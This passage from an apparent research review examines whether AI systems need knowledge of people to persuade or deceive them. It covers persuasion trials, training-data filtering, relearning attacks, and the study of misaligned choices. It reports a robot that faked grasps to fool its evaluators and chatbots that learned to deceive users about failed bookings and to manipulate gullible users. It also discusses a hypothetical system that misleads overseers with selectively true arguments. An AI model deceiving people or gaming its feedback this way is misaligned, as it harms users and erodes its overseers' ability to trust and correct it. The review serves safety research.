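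The format of the debates may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. Knowing which argument will appeal to a particular reader may help a good deal in so little space, whereas a model that can write at length can try several. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in GPT-4's writing style when it had personal information, so they suspect that the information changed which issues it raised.

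In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4's messages were no more persuasive when it tailored them to the reader's attributes. This may be because the best case for a policy is much the same for everyone, or because GPT-4 had a mistaken picture of what particular groups believe, in which case accurate knowledge might have helped. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their result does not rule out effective tailoring, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it. Together, the trials suggest that facts about an individual sometimes help with persuasion, but they are clearly not necessary.

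### Forbidding facts and arguments

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments on belief in conspiracy theories, with a total of 2,193 adults in the United States. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarised the belief in one statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only those who gave at least 50. They then discussed the theory with an AI that argued against it, and rated the statement again.

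The first experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants. Each condition changed one feature of the original conversation.

| Condition | What changed | People | Average fall in belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | The AI kept its replies as short as it could | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
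| Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Adversarial | Participants were told that the exchange was a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the belief before giving their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
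| No Facts | The AI could not use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the No Facts condition was clearly less effective than the baseline. Costello and colleagues estimate the difference at 7.2 points, with a 95 percent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 2.8 to 11.4.

The AI in the No Facts condition still told participants that the theory was false, but it argued with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91 percent of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It built as much rapport as the baseline AI did. A system that understood people well but knew nothing about the subject might argue in roughly this way, and the approach achieved about a third of the baseline effect. Some of that third may not have been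 persuasion, because in the second experiment, belief also fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

That second experiment had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 points after a single message the AI wrote for that participant. Compared with the control group, the estimated effects were 13.1 points (9.7 to 16.5) and 10.3 points (6.9 to 13.7). The AI could therefore have most of its effect without adjusting its argument to the person's reactions.

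Costello and colleagues could detect only large differences. In the first experiment, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting the impact of a change in the conversation only if it weakened the effect by about 6 or 7 points. Rapport or an appearance of neutrality might therefore still add a few points. The No Facts instruction also removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and logical argument, so the result does not show which mattered most.

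Facts about a subject can also include facts about people. One of the AI's arguments was that if the moon landing had been faked, thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for over 50 years. That argument depends on knowing how bad people are at keeping secrets. A filter that removed everything about human behaviour would remove this argument too, but the AI could still explain that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.

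### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2025 trials on politics, which randomly assigned models one of eight instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any instruction. Two instructions that drew more heavily on psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on a long, sympathetic exchange about the listener's experience.

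The researchers then used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they had created. The researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so this is an association. In Costello and colleagues' Concise condition, the AI made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, with no detectable loss of effect, so it may be enough to have the right claims.

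Training models to persuade had about as large an effect as instructing them to use facts. The most successful method used a *reward model*, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points with openly available models, but only about 0.6 with the leading commercial models. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had no significant effect.

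The reward model is itself a model of people, so the gain from using it is evidence that knowledge of people helps. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the reward model also led the openly available models to make more claims, but only 1.15 more per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. This calculation is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions, but it suggests that most of the gain came from choosing better claims or presenting them better.

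### Against people who persuade for a living

If AI systems owed their success to an unusual understanding of people, skilled human persuaders would be the natural comparison. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint, made that comparison in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems argued with members of the public about British policies, and so did several groups of people:

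- 132 ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points;
- 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points;
- 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points;
- 19 professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points.

The AI systems beat all four groups, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. The debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours each. Later, 43 of them returned for training in which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Their score rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was not significant, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead (2.5 to 5.7).

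The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Normally the AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, close to what the debaters managed, it did no better than they did (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). The limits reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 but did not change what the AI knew about people. Participants also said that the AI's arguments were weaker and that they had learned less.

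The number of claims does not fully explain the results here either. Coaching led the debaters to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, which implies that they made between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Each extra claim may add less than the one before, or the debaters may have chosen or presented theirs better.

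In the last experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation on another topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. When they contacted participants again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effects on political opinion also faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

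### When the persuader has to ask

The trials so far don't show whether an AI can work out what a particular person knows and wants, or whether it needs to. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which working this out can decide the result. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target doesn't know four of them.

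The target starts out favouring a proposal other than the persuader's. It will switch to the persuader's if it learns two particular facts, but will choose a third if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, and which ones depends on what the target knows and values. The persuader can see this information in one version of the game but has to ask for it in the other.

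In the first experiment the target was a simple program, the "rational bot," which answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose what best suited its assigned values. Random guessing rarely works against it. Suppose a persuader reveals a randomly chosen fact six times, with repeats allowed. The chance of avoiding both of the facts that would spoil the plan is (7/9)⁶, or about 0.22. If it avoids them, the chance of revealing both useful facts is about 0.34, so the chance of winning is 0.22 × 0.34, or about 7.5 percent. No other number of random guesses gives a better chance.

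Moore and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The human results against the bot came from 124 people in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which found the same weakness in OpenAI's o1-preview. In two further experiments, people took the bot's place, first holding values the researchers assigned them (152 participants) and then their own (79 participants). The table shows the share of games each persuader won.

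| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% (about 200 games) | 29% (202 games) |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% (about 200 games) | 22% (199 games) |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% (43 games) | 34% (44 games) |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% (35 games) | 35% (62 games) |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% (23 games) | 37% (57 games) |
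| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% (18 games) | 54% (48 games) |

When o3 had to find out what the bot knew and valued, it did no better than chance. It revealed about twice as many facts as the human persuaders and asked fewer questions. With people as targets, it used a similar approach and won about half of its games. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when persuaders were told what the targets knew and valued.

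When the targets had assigned values that o3 could not see, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that its messages in those games would have convinced the bot 2 percent of the time. o3 persuaded people more often partly because they are more helpful than the bot. They mention what they care about without being asked, and if two proposals seem equally good, they may choose the one the persuader wants. People were not simply making bad decisions, since 19 percent of the games in this experiment ended better for the human target than they would have for the bot, and none ended worse. When people had their own values, o3 could also try to change those, and in one game it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

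The percentages make these results look more certain than they are. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit the target's values. The 94 percent comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the bot because it planned poorly over several steps or expected a more cooperative partner. o3 dates from April 2025, and newer models may be better at asking.

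Still, the results help explain why personal information made so little difference in the political trials. In Moore and colleagues' game, the persuader learns exactly which facts the target is missing and what it wants. Someone's age and party reveal much less about which argument will work. Knowledge of the target is also almost a requirement in the game, because the target is a bot that can't be persuaded any other way. People can be persuaded in other ways, so a persuader can often manage without that knowledge.

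### The knowledge that stayed in the models

Every system in these trials had learned from huge amounts of human writing, so the trials don't show that an AI could persuade people without any model of humans. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to inform people and not persuade them, the instruction changed how it argued, but it could still draw on what it had learned about how people explain things, what they find relevant and which objections they raise.

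Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may rely on associations between messages and reactions, whereas people understand that beliefs and desires cause others' actions. Even if so, such associations are still human models, like the video recommender's predictions. A direct test would have to compare a model that had learned about people in the usual way with an otherwise similar one that had not.

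The setting also limits how far the results apply. Most participants were online volunteers paid to read what the AI wrote, and they had little to lose by changing an answer. By contrast, an operator deciding whether to give a system more machines might ask a colleague or check the figures.

Persuading someone with facts also differs from manipulating them, which means subverting their reasoning. If an AI's explanation of the evidence convinces a man that the moon landing wasn't faked, his reasoning has worked as it should. But factual arguments can mislead. In Moore and colleagues' game, the persuader wins by telling the truth selectively, since a target who knew everything would choose differently. In the 2025 political trials, 19 percent of the AI's claims were rated inaccurate, and the instructions and training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the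 2026 trials, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Influence within a subject

The most important finding for a domain-restricted system is that so much of the effect depended on knowledge of the subject. Developers would leave that knowledge in because the system needs it to do its job. The transit planner, for example, would know far more about tunnels, costs and passenger numbers than most of its reviewers. It could give them 30 accurate reasons to approve a route and leave out the one reason against it. It would need enough ordinary language to explain itself, but it would not have to know the reviewers' personalities or politics. A system that also understood its reviewers might do this better. The planner would have much less to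 say about other subjects.

This affects the choice of what to exclude. In the worked example, persuading an operator required knowledge of both human minds and overseers. Suppose the system could instead argue on technical grounds that it needs more computing power, without mentioning a method that would make the extra machines unnecessary. It might then need to know only about computing and that someone approves such requests. Removing knowledge of human minds, the system's own situation and the economy would no longer block every route. If the system's job also required knowledge of computing, the only one of the original four blocking sets that would still work is the one that removes knowledge of overseers, the system's own situation and the economy. The loss of usefulness would then rise from 8 points to 9.

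Developers could also limit how much the system writes. In the 2026 trials, making the AI's replies short and slow removed its whole advantage over the coached debaters, though it kept all its knowledge. But it was still as persuasive as the debaters, moving opinion by almost 10 points. A length limit would do little about a short, accurate and one-sided report, which only a reviewer with independent knowledge of the subject is likely to catch.

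## Models trained without part of the usual knowledge

The persuasion trials left the models' general knowledge of people in place. Developers can exclude a category of knowledge, such as one from a blocking set, only while they build the model. Since 2025, several teams have tried this with subjects such as weapons and medicine.

### How developers filter training data

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text. Developers can therefore try to keep it ignorant of a subject by taking out the text that teaches it. The usual procedure has five steps:

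1. Choose the category and decide where it ends, for instance whether "medicine" includes the biology of cells.
2. Train a *classifier*, a small model that scores text by how likely it is to belong to the category. It learns from examples that experts or a larger model have labelled.
3. Run the classifier over the training data and remove whatever scores above a chosen threshold.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining text, and another on the unfiltered text for comparison.
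5. Test both models on the removed subject and on neighbouring subjects that the filtered model should still know.

Training from scratch is expensive, so developers could instead train a finished model to forget particular knowledge, which researchers call *unlearning*. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo the existing methods.

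### Weapons, biology and medicine

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples did almost as well.

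The researchers also combined the two, with Sonnet checking what the small model had flagged. An AI trained on the data they filtered this way did slightly better on questions about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they had used to compare the classifiers. Developers therefore have to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered data and testing what it knows, not only by how well the filter sorts sample documents.

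Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model's margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. General knowledge, programming and prose did not get significantly worse. When the researchers filtered more aggressively, the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues call the model medium-sized but do not give its exact size or say how much text they removed. The unfiltered model also did little better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work on a model that would otherwise score much higher.

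O'Brien and colleagues got a stronger result with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data, they had a language model extract key terms, such as "pathogen," from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36 percent in the final part. In a weaker version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final part and approved nearly half, so the filter removed only 4.96 percent of that part's documents.

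Someone who knows no biology can score 46 percent on the standard four-option test by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that presents each option separately and measures the probability the model assigns to it. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

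Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. One article in their data is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to discard the whole article or keep that sentence, whereas a token filter can remove just the sentence. Rathi and Radford filtered tokens in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model still reads the medical words but does not learn to predict them. *Removal* also replaces those words with a placeholder.

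Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier read the text on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program.

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth. Models trained with either kind of filter scored about as well as guessing on questions from two medical exams. Token filtering also made written answers to users' health questions roughly ten times less correct. One model's answer described dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. Token filtering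 slightly reduced knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects further from medicine.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse, because a much larger model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Whether larger models need more extensive filtering was an open question in 2026, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

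Filtering more aggressively would help, but it would also weaken the model's general performance. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. The more they removed, the worse the models became at everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies the removal of low-quality text rather than particular subjects. It finds that sufficiently large models benefit even from text that developers would normally consider poor. Removing a broad category may therefore deprive a model of some useful training, even when most of the removed text looks worthless.

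Some developers already release models trained on filtered data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Those viruses are easy to list, but nobody has a comparable list of all the texts that teach something about human minds.

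### Training the knowledge back in

Someone who obtains a copy of a filtered model can try to teach it what the developers left out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models on text about the removed biology for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge.

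But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the amount used in the original training. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who could run it could easily run it for longer. They think the harder part may be getting good training material, since the collection of weapons-related documents and tests they used cost its developers more than $200,000 to create. Good material would be much easier to get for psychology, because anyone can find textbooks, novels and advice columns.

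Rathi and Radford compared their filters with a leading unlearning method by measuring how many tokens an attacker needed to bring the largest models back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text. The attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

Developers may be able to make relearning even harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also alternated normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. In models with a billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model then took an attacker more than 20 times as many medical tokens as it did after filtering alone.

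In all these tests, someone was deliberately restoring the missing knowledge, but developers might also restore it by accident in later training. As Garrabrant and Shah agreed in their debate, a system learns something about the people who train it by judging its reasoning. A system might also regain skills such as theory of mind while learning to solve problems. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding existing models for correct answers can bring out theory of mind, provided they cannot get the answers by shortcuts. The paper aims to improve this ability, not to restore it after filtering, so it doesn't show how quickly a filtered model would acquire it.

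### Looking it up

A model can also use facts that were filtered out of its training data if someone supplies them later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so this result does not show that a filtered model could learn a whole field by reading about it.

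*Circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, worked better here. Models with this safeguard often failed even when the answer was in the text. Combining it with filtering gave some protection against both further training and lookup. But no model resisted an attacker who trained it on the subject and then gave it the relevant passage.

O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine can find the dangerous information, people could search for it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reassuring about people misusing the model, but much less so about the system itself causing harm, because looking up how its overseers work would greatly help it mislead them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on AI's internal workings, also concludes that online retrieval limits what filtering can guarantee.

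A system may learn some of what was withheld even without internet access. The people who check the transit planner's work might send back comments on its last plan that show nobody opens the appendix on costs. The planner would then know something useful about its overseers, even if its developers had removed every document about psychology and human supervision from its training data. To prevent this, the developers would have to filter what the planner receives during use, including ordinary messages about its work.

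### Working it out from what remains

A model may be able to infer the missing facts even if nobody supplies them. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by giving five real cities, including Paris, invented names such as "City 50337" and training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict their distances from other cities. All the other cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training document identified "City 50337".

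The distances together identify the city. A place at a known distance from Sydney must lie on a particular circle on the globe. A second distance gives another circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. The model had about 5,000 examples for each city, with small errors added to the distances. When the researchers asked it which city a made-up name stood for, it answered correctly 56 percent of the time on average. It could also often identify a typical food from the city's country. It did both without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

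Working out that a new name refers to Paris is easier than recovering a subject that developers have filtered out, because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris. A filtered model might have nothing comparable to connect the clues to. In another experiment, though, the models learned how often an invented coin landed heads, which they could not have known in advance and no single flip could reveal. Models trained on coins that landed heads 80 percent of the time gave that figure a higher probability than models trained on 70 percent coins did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin a model had learned from in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all 8 for GPT-4.

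Treutlein and colleagues found the ability to combine clues unreliable, especially for more complicated facts, and thought models of the time were unlikely to use it in ways that mattered for safety. They also built their datasets to contain plenty of clues. Real training data contain far more irrelevant text, which could make the clues harder to combine, but they are also more varied, which could help. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so the ability may improve with model size.

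Later work found that models can infer facts about themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe the behaviour they had been trained to show. If a model can learn which behaviour is rewarded simply by being trained, removing documents about AI training will not prevent this. It is still unclear how often such inference matters in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

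Knowledge of people is particularly hard to hide from an AI because people make almost everything in the training data. The post *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers an AI that should answer questions honestly but might instead learn to predict what people would say. Hiding information about people would make this prediction harder, but the things people make reveal how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. The answers that people reward during training also reveal much about how they see the world. The post compares the approach to "security through obscurity," in which a system is safe only as long as nobody discovers how it works. It favors methods that would still work if the AI understood people well.

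This applies even to the abstract problems in Hubinger's STEM AI plan. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that tasks such as solving puzzles carry at least a little information about whoever designed them. For instance, most problems in a collection of mathematics exams have neat answers and take a few minutes to solve, which suggests something about the patience and abilities of the people who take them. This is far less than a system would need to know to persuade an operator to do something, but developers still cannot assume that a system knows nothing about people just because none of its training problems mention them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training systems in computer-generated virtual worlds, which they think would be much less likely to produce models of humans than training on text and video made by people.

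It would also be hard to check whether a system had learned about people anyway. A reply to the post on hiding information discusses training a second model to extract the forbidden facts from the first model's internal states, while training the first model to prevent this. But a second model that already knew about people could answer correctly without extracting anything. If the second model knew nothing about people and had little time to learn, the first model might easily disguise what it knew.

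### Removing text about AI

The study that comes closest to removing situational awareness changed what models had read about AI systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that a model that reads many stories about treacherous AIs might learn to behave like one. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters:

- One model learned from ordinary text.
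- For another, the researchers filtered out general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.30 percent of the data in the main part of training and 7.88 percent in the final part.
- A third model learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AIs behave badly. These made up about 1 percent of its training data.
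- The last model learned from ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AIs behave well.

The researchers then asked the models how an AI assistant would act in thousands of invented situations. Each question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own goals. The researchers based some questions on articles about AI safety and others on textbooks. The artificial documents covered situations from the article questions only. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training to make it a safe and helpful assistant.

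| Training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. It had little effect on general ability. Once every model had gone through the same further training, the filtered model averaged 48 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 49 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with stories of well-behaved AIs throughout its training averaged 45 percent. But when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time even after the further training, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

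These figures do not show that a model needs the removed knowledge to misbehave. Tice and colleagues say they measured what the models were inclined to choose, not their ability to carry it out. Each question described the misaligned action in full, so the model did not have to know about it or think of it. The filtered model also kept basic knowledge about AI, and the prompts told the models to answer as an AI assistant. The filtered model still chose the misaligned action in a fifth to a third of cases.

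The best-behaved model was also trained on more text about misbehaviour by AIs than the filtered one. In many of the added stories, an AI considers the misaligned action and decides against it. A model can therefore know more about harmful strategies and be less inclined to use them. After the further training, even the model given extra stories about badly behaved AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in later training.

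Training each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues could not repeat it with different random starting points. The study therefore can't show how much its results varied by chance.

Leaving material out of training can change a system's motives as well as limit what it can do, and the change in motives can make the system safer or less safe. For example, developers who removed all discussion of deceptive AIs might also remove the examples that would have taught a system to reject deception.

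### The experiment that is missing

The weapons, biology and medicine studies removed fairly narrow technical subjects, and Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI but kept the basic facts. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that removed all knowledge of psychology, or all situational awareness, and then tested the model for manipulation or deception. Claims that a model needs either one to manipulate or deceive therefore still lack this kind of evidence. For example, *AI Deception* predicts that situational awareness would help a model tell training from real use and judge whether a deception would succeed. A removal experiment could show how well a model does these things without it.

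Chen and colleagues propose training models without papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people or sabotage their work. Rathi and Radford suggest removing information about how developers test and monitor AIs, including *honeypots*, situations that developers set up to tempt an AI into misbehaving. They expect their results would probably extend to such material.

Filtering training data may work better for facts about testing than for psychology. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. To explain why their own filter worked much better, O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering can remove precise facts that only a few documents contain, but works badly for general tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. The details of a particular honeypot are precise facts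 that few documents describe. Knowledge of people is partly factual too, but a model can pick it up from nearly every novel, news report and argument between strangers. The fact that the system is an AI is also precise, but its instructions may state it every time someone uses the system.

To test whether a model needs knowledge of people's thoughts and motives to persuade them, researchers could train two models, remove text on that subject from one model's data, and put both through the same persuasion trial. The filter would probably have to remove so much text that the model would also write less well, and it might persuade fewer people for that reason alone. A third model, trained with the same amount of text removed at random, would help separate the two explanations. The researchers would also have to repeat the trial after giving the filtered model a psychology textbook, since a real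 system might have access to one.

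## Observed cases of harm without the expected knowledge

Some AI systems have never read anything about people, and at least one of them learned to mislead people anyway.

### The robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's judgements instead of a written goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes the method. The program starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. The system then estimates the *reward function*, a formula for scoring behaviour, that best explains these choices. The program practises whatever scores highly. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an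 hour.

Another robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging the clips into thinking it was holding the object.

To fake a grasp, the robot only had to learn that a certain hand position scored well. It did not need to know that someone was watching, where they were watching from, or what they would conclude, though an analyst would probably have listed all three as requirements.

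The training system did contain a human model in the broad sense, because the reward function predicted which clip a person would prefer. But the reward function didn't have to represent what that person believed. It would have given the fake grasp the same high score if the evaluators had seen through the trick and liked it. People judged less than 1 percent of what Christiano and colleagues' programs did, and the reward function scored the rest, so a few mistaken judgements could affect a lot of behaviour that nobody watched.

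### How reward can take the place of knowledge

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a misleading tactic can spread. Suppose that a robot attempts a real grasp 90 percent of the time and a fake one 10 percent of the time. Real grasps are difficult, so evaluators approve only 5 percent of those attempts, but they approve 50 percent of the fakes. In a simple form of learning, each round of training multiplies a tactic's share by its approval rate and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. After one round, the share of fakes is

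0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.05 / 0.095, or about 0.53.

After two rounds it is 0.92, and after three it is 0.99. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also make rewarded behaviour more common.

The calculation includes how often people approve but not why. The evaluators approve the fakes because they can't judge depth from one camera, and the robot benefits from this weakness without representing it. Richens and colleagues' theorem on agents that pursue immediate outcomes is consistent with this, since such an agent needs to know only which action is best. The robot deceived the evaluators by Park and colleagues' definition, but probably not if deception requires an intention to cause a false belief.

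Removing knowledge would not have prevented this behavior, because the robot used none of the categories of knowledge that developers might leave out. OpenAI prevented it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluators to judge.

The robot didn't understand its evaluators, so it could find another trick only through more trial and error. A system that did understand them might have worked out what else they would overlook. But training on human feedback revises a system repeatedly, so the pressure toward flaws that audits miss may be stronger than Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planner example suggests.

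Reward can also strengthen only what a system already does. If the robot in the calculation had never tried a fake grasp, the share of fake grasps would have stayed at zero. A robot moving at random may well put its hand in front of a camera, but random text will never persuade someone to give up their savings. A system would probably have to know a good deal about language and people already to write such persuasive text often enough for training to reward it.

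### Chatbots that singled out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied systems that did have this knowledge. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by other language models. These users sometimes gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained the model to produce more of what users liked. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations in four settings.

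| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Help with a booking | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | Having taken the action, which the simulation made a good experience | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the action |
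| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The starting model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but it gave some bad advice and a fair amount of political flattery. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

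In these experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users do so. Their short background texts suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' texts described independent people. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes in those users and behave properly with the rest.

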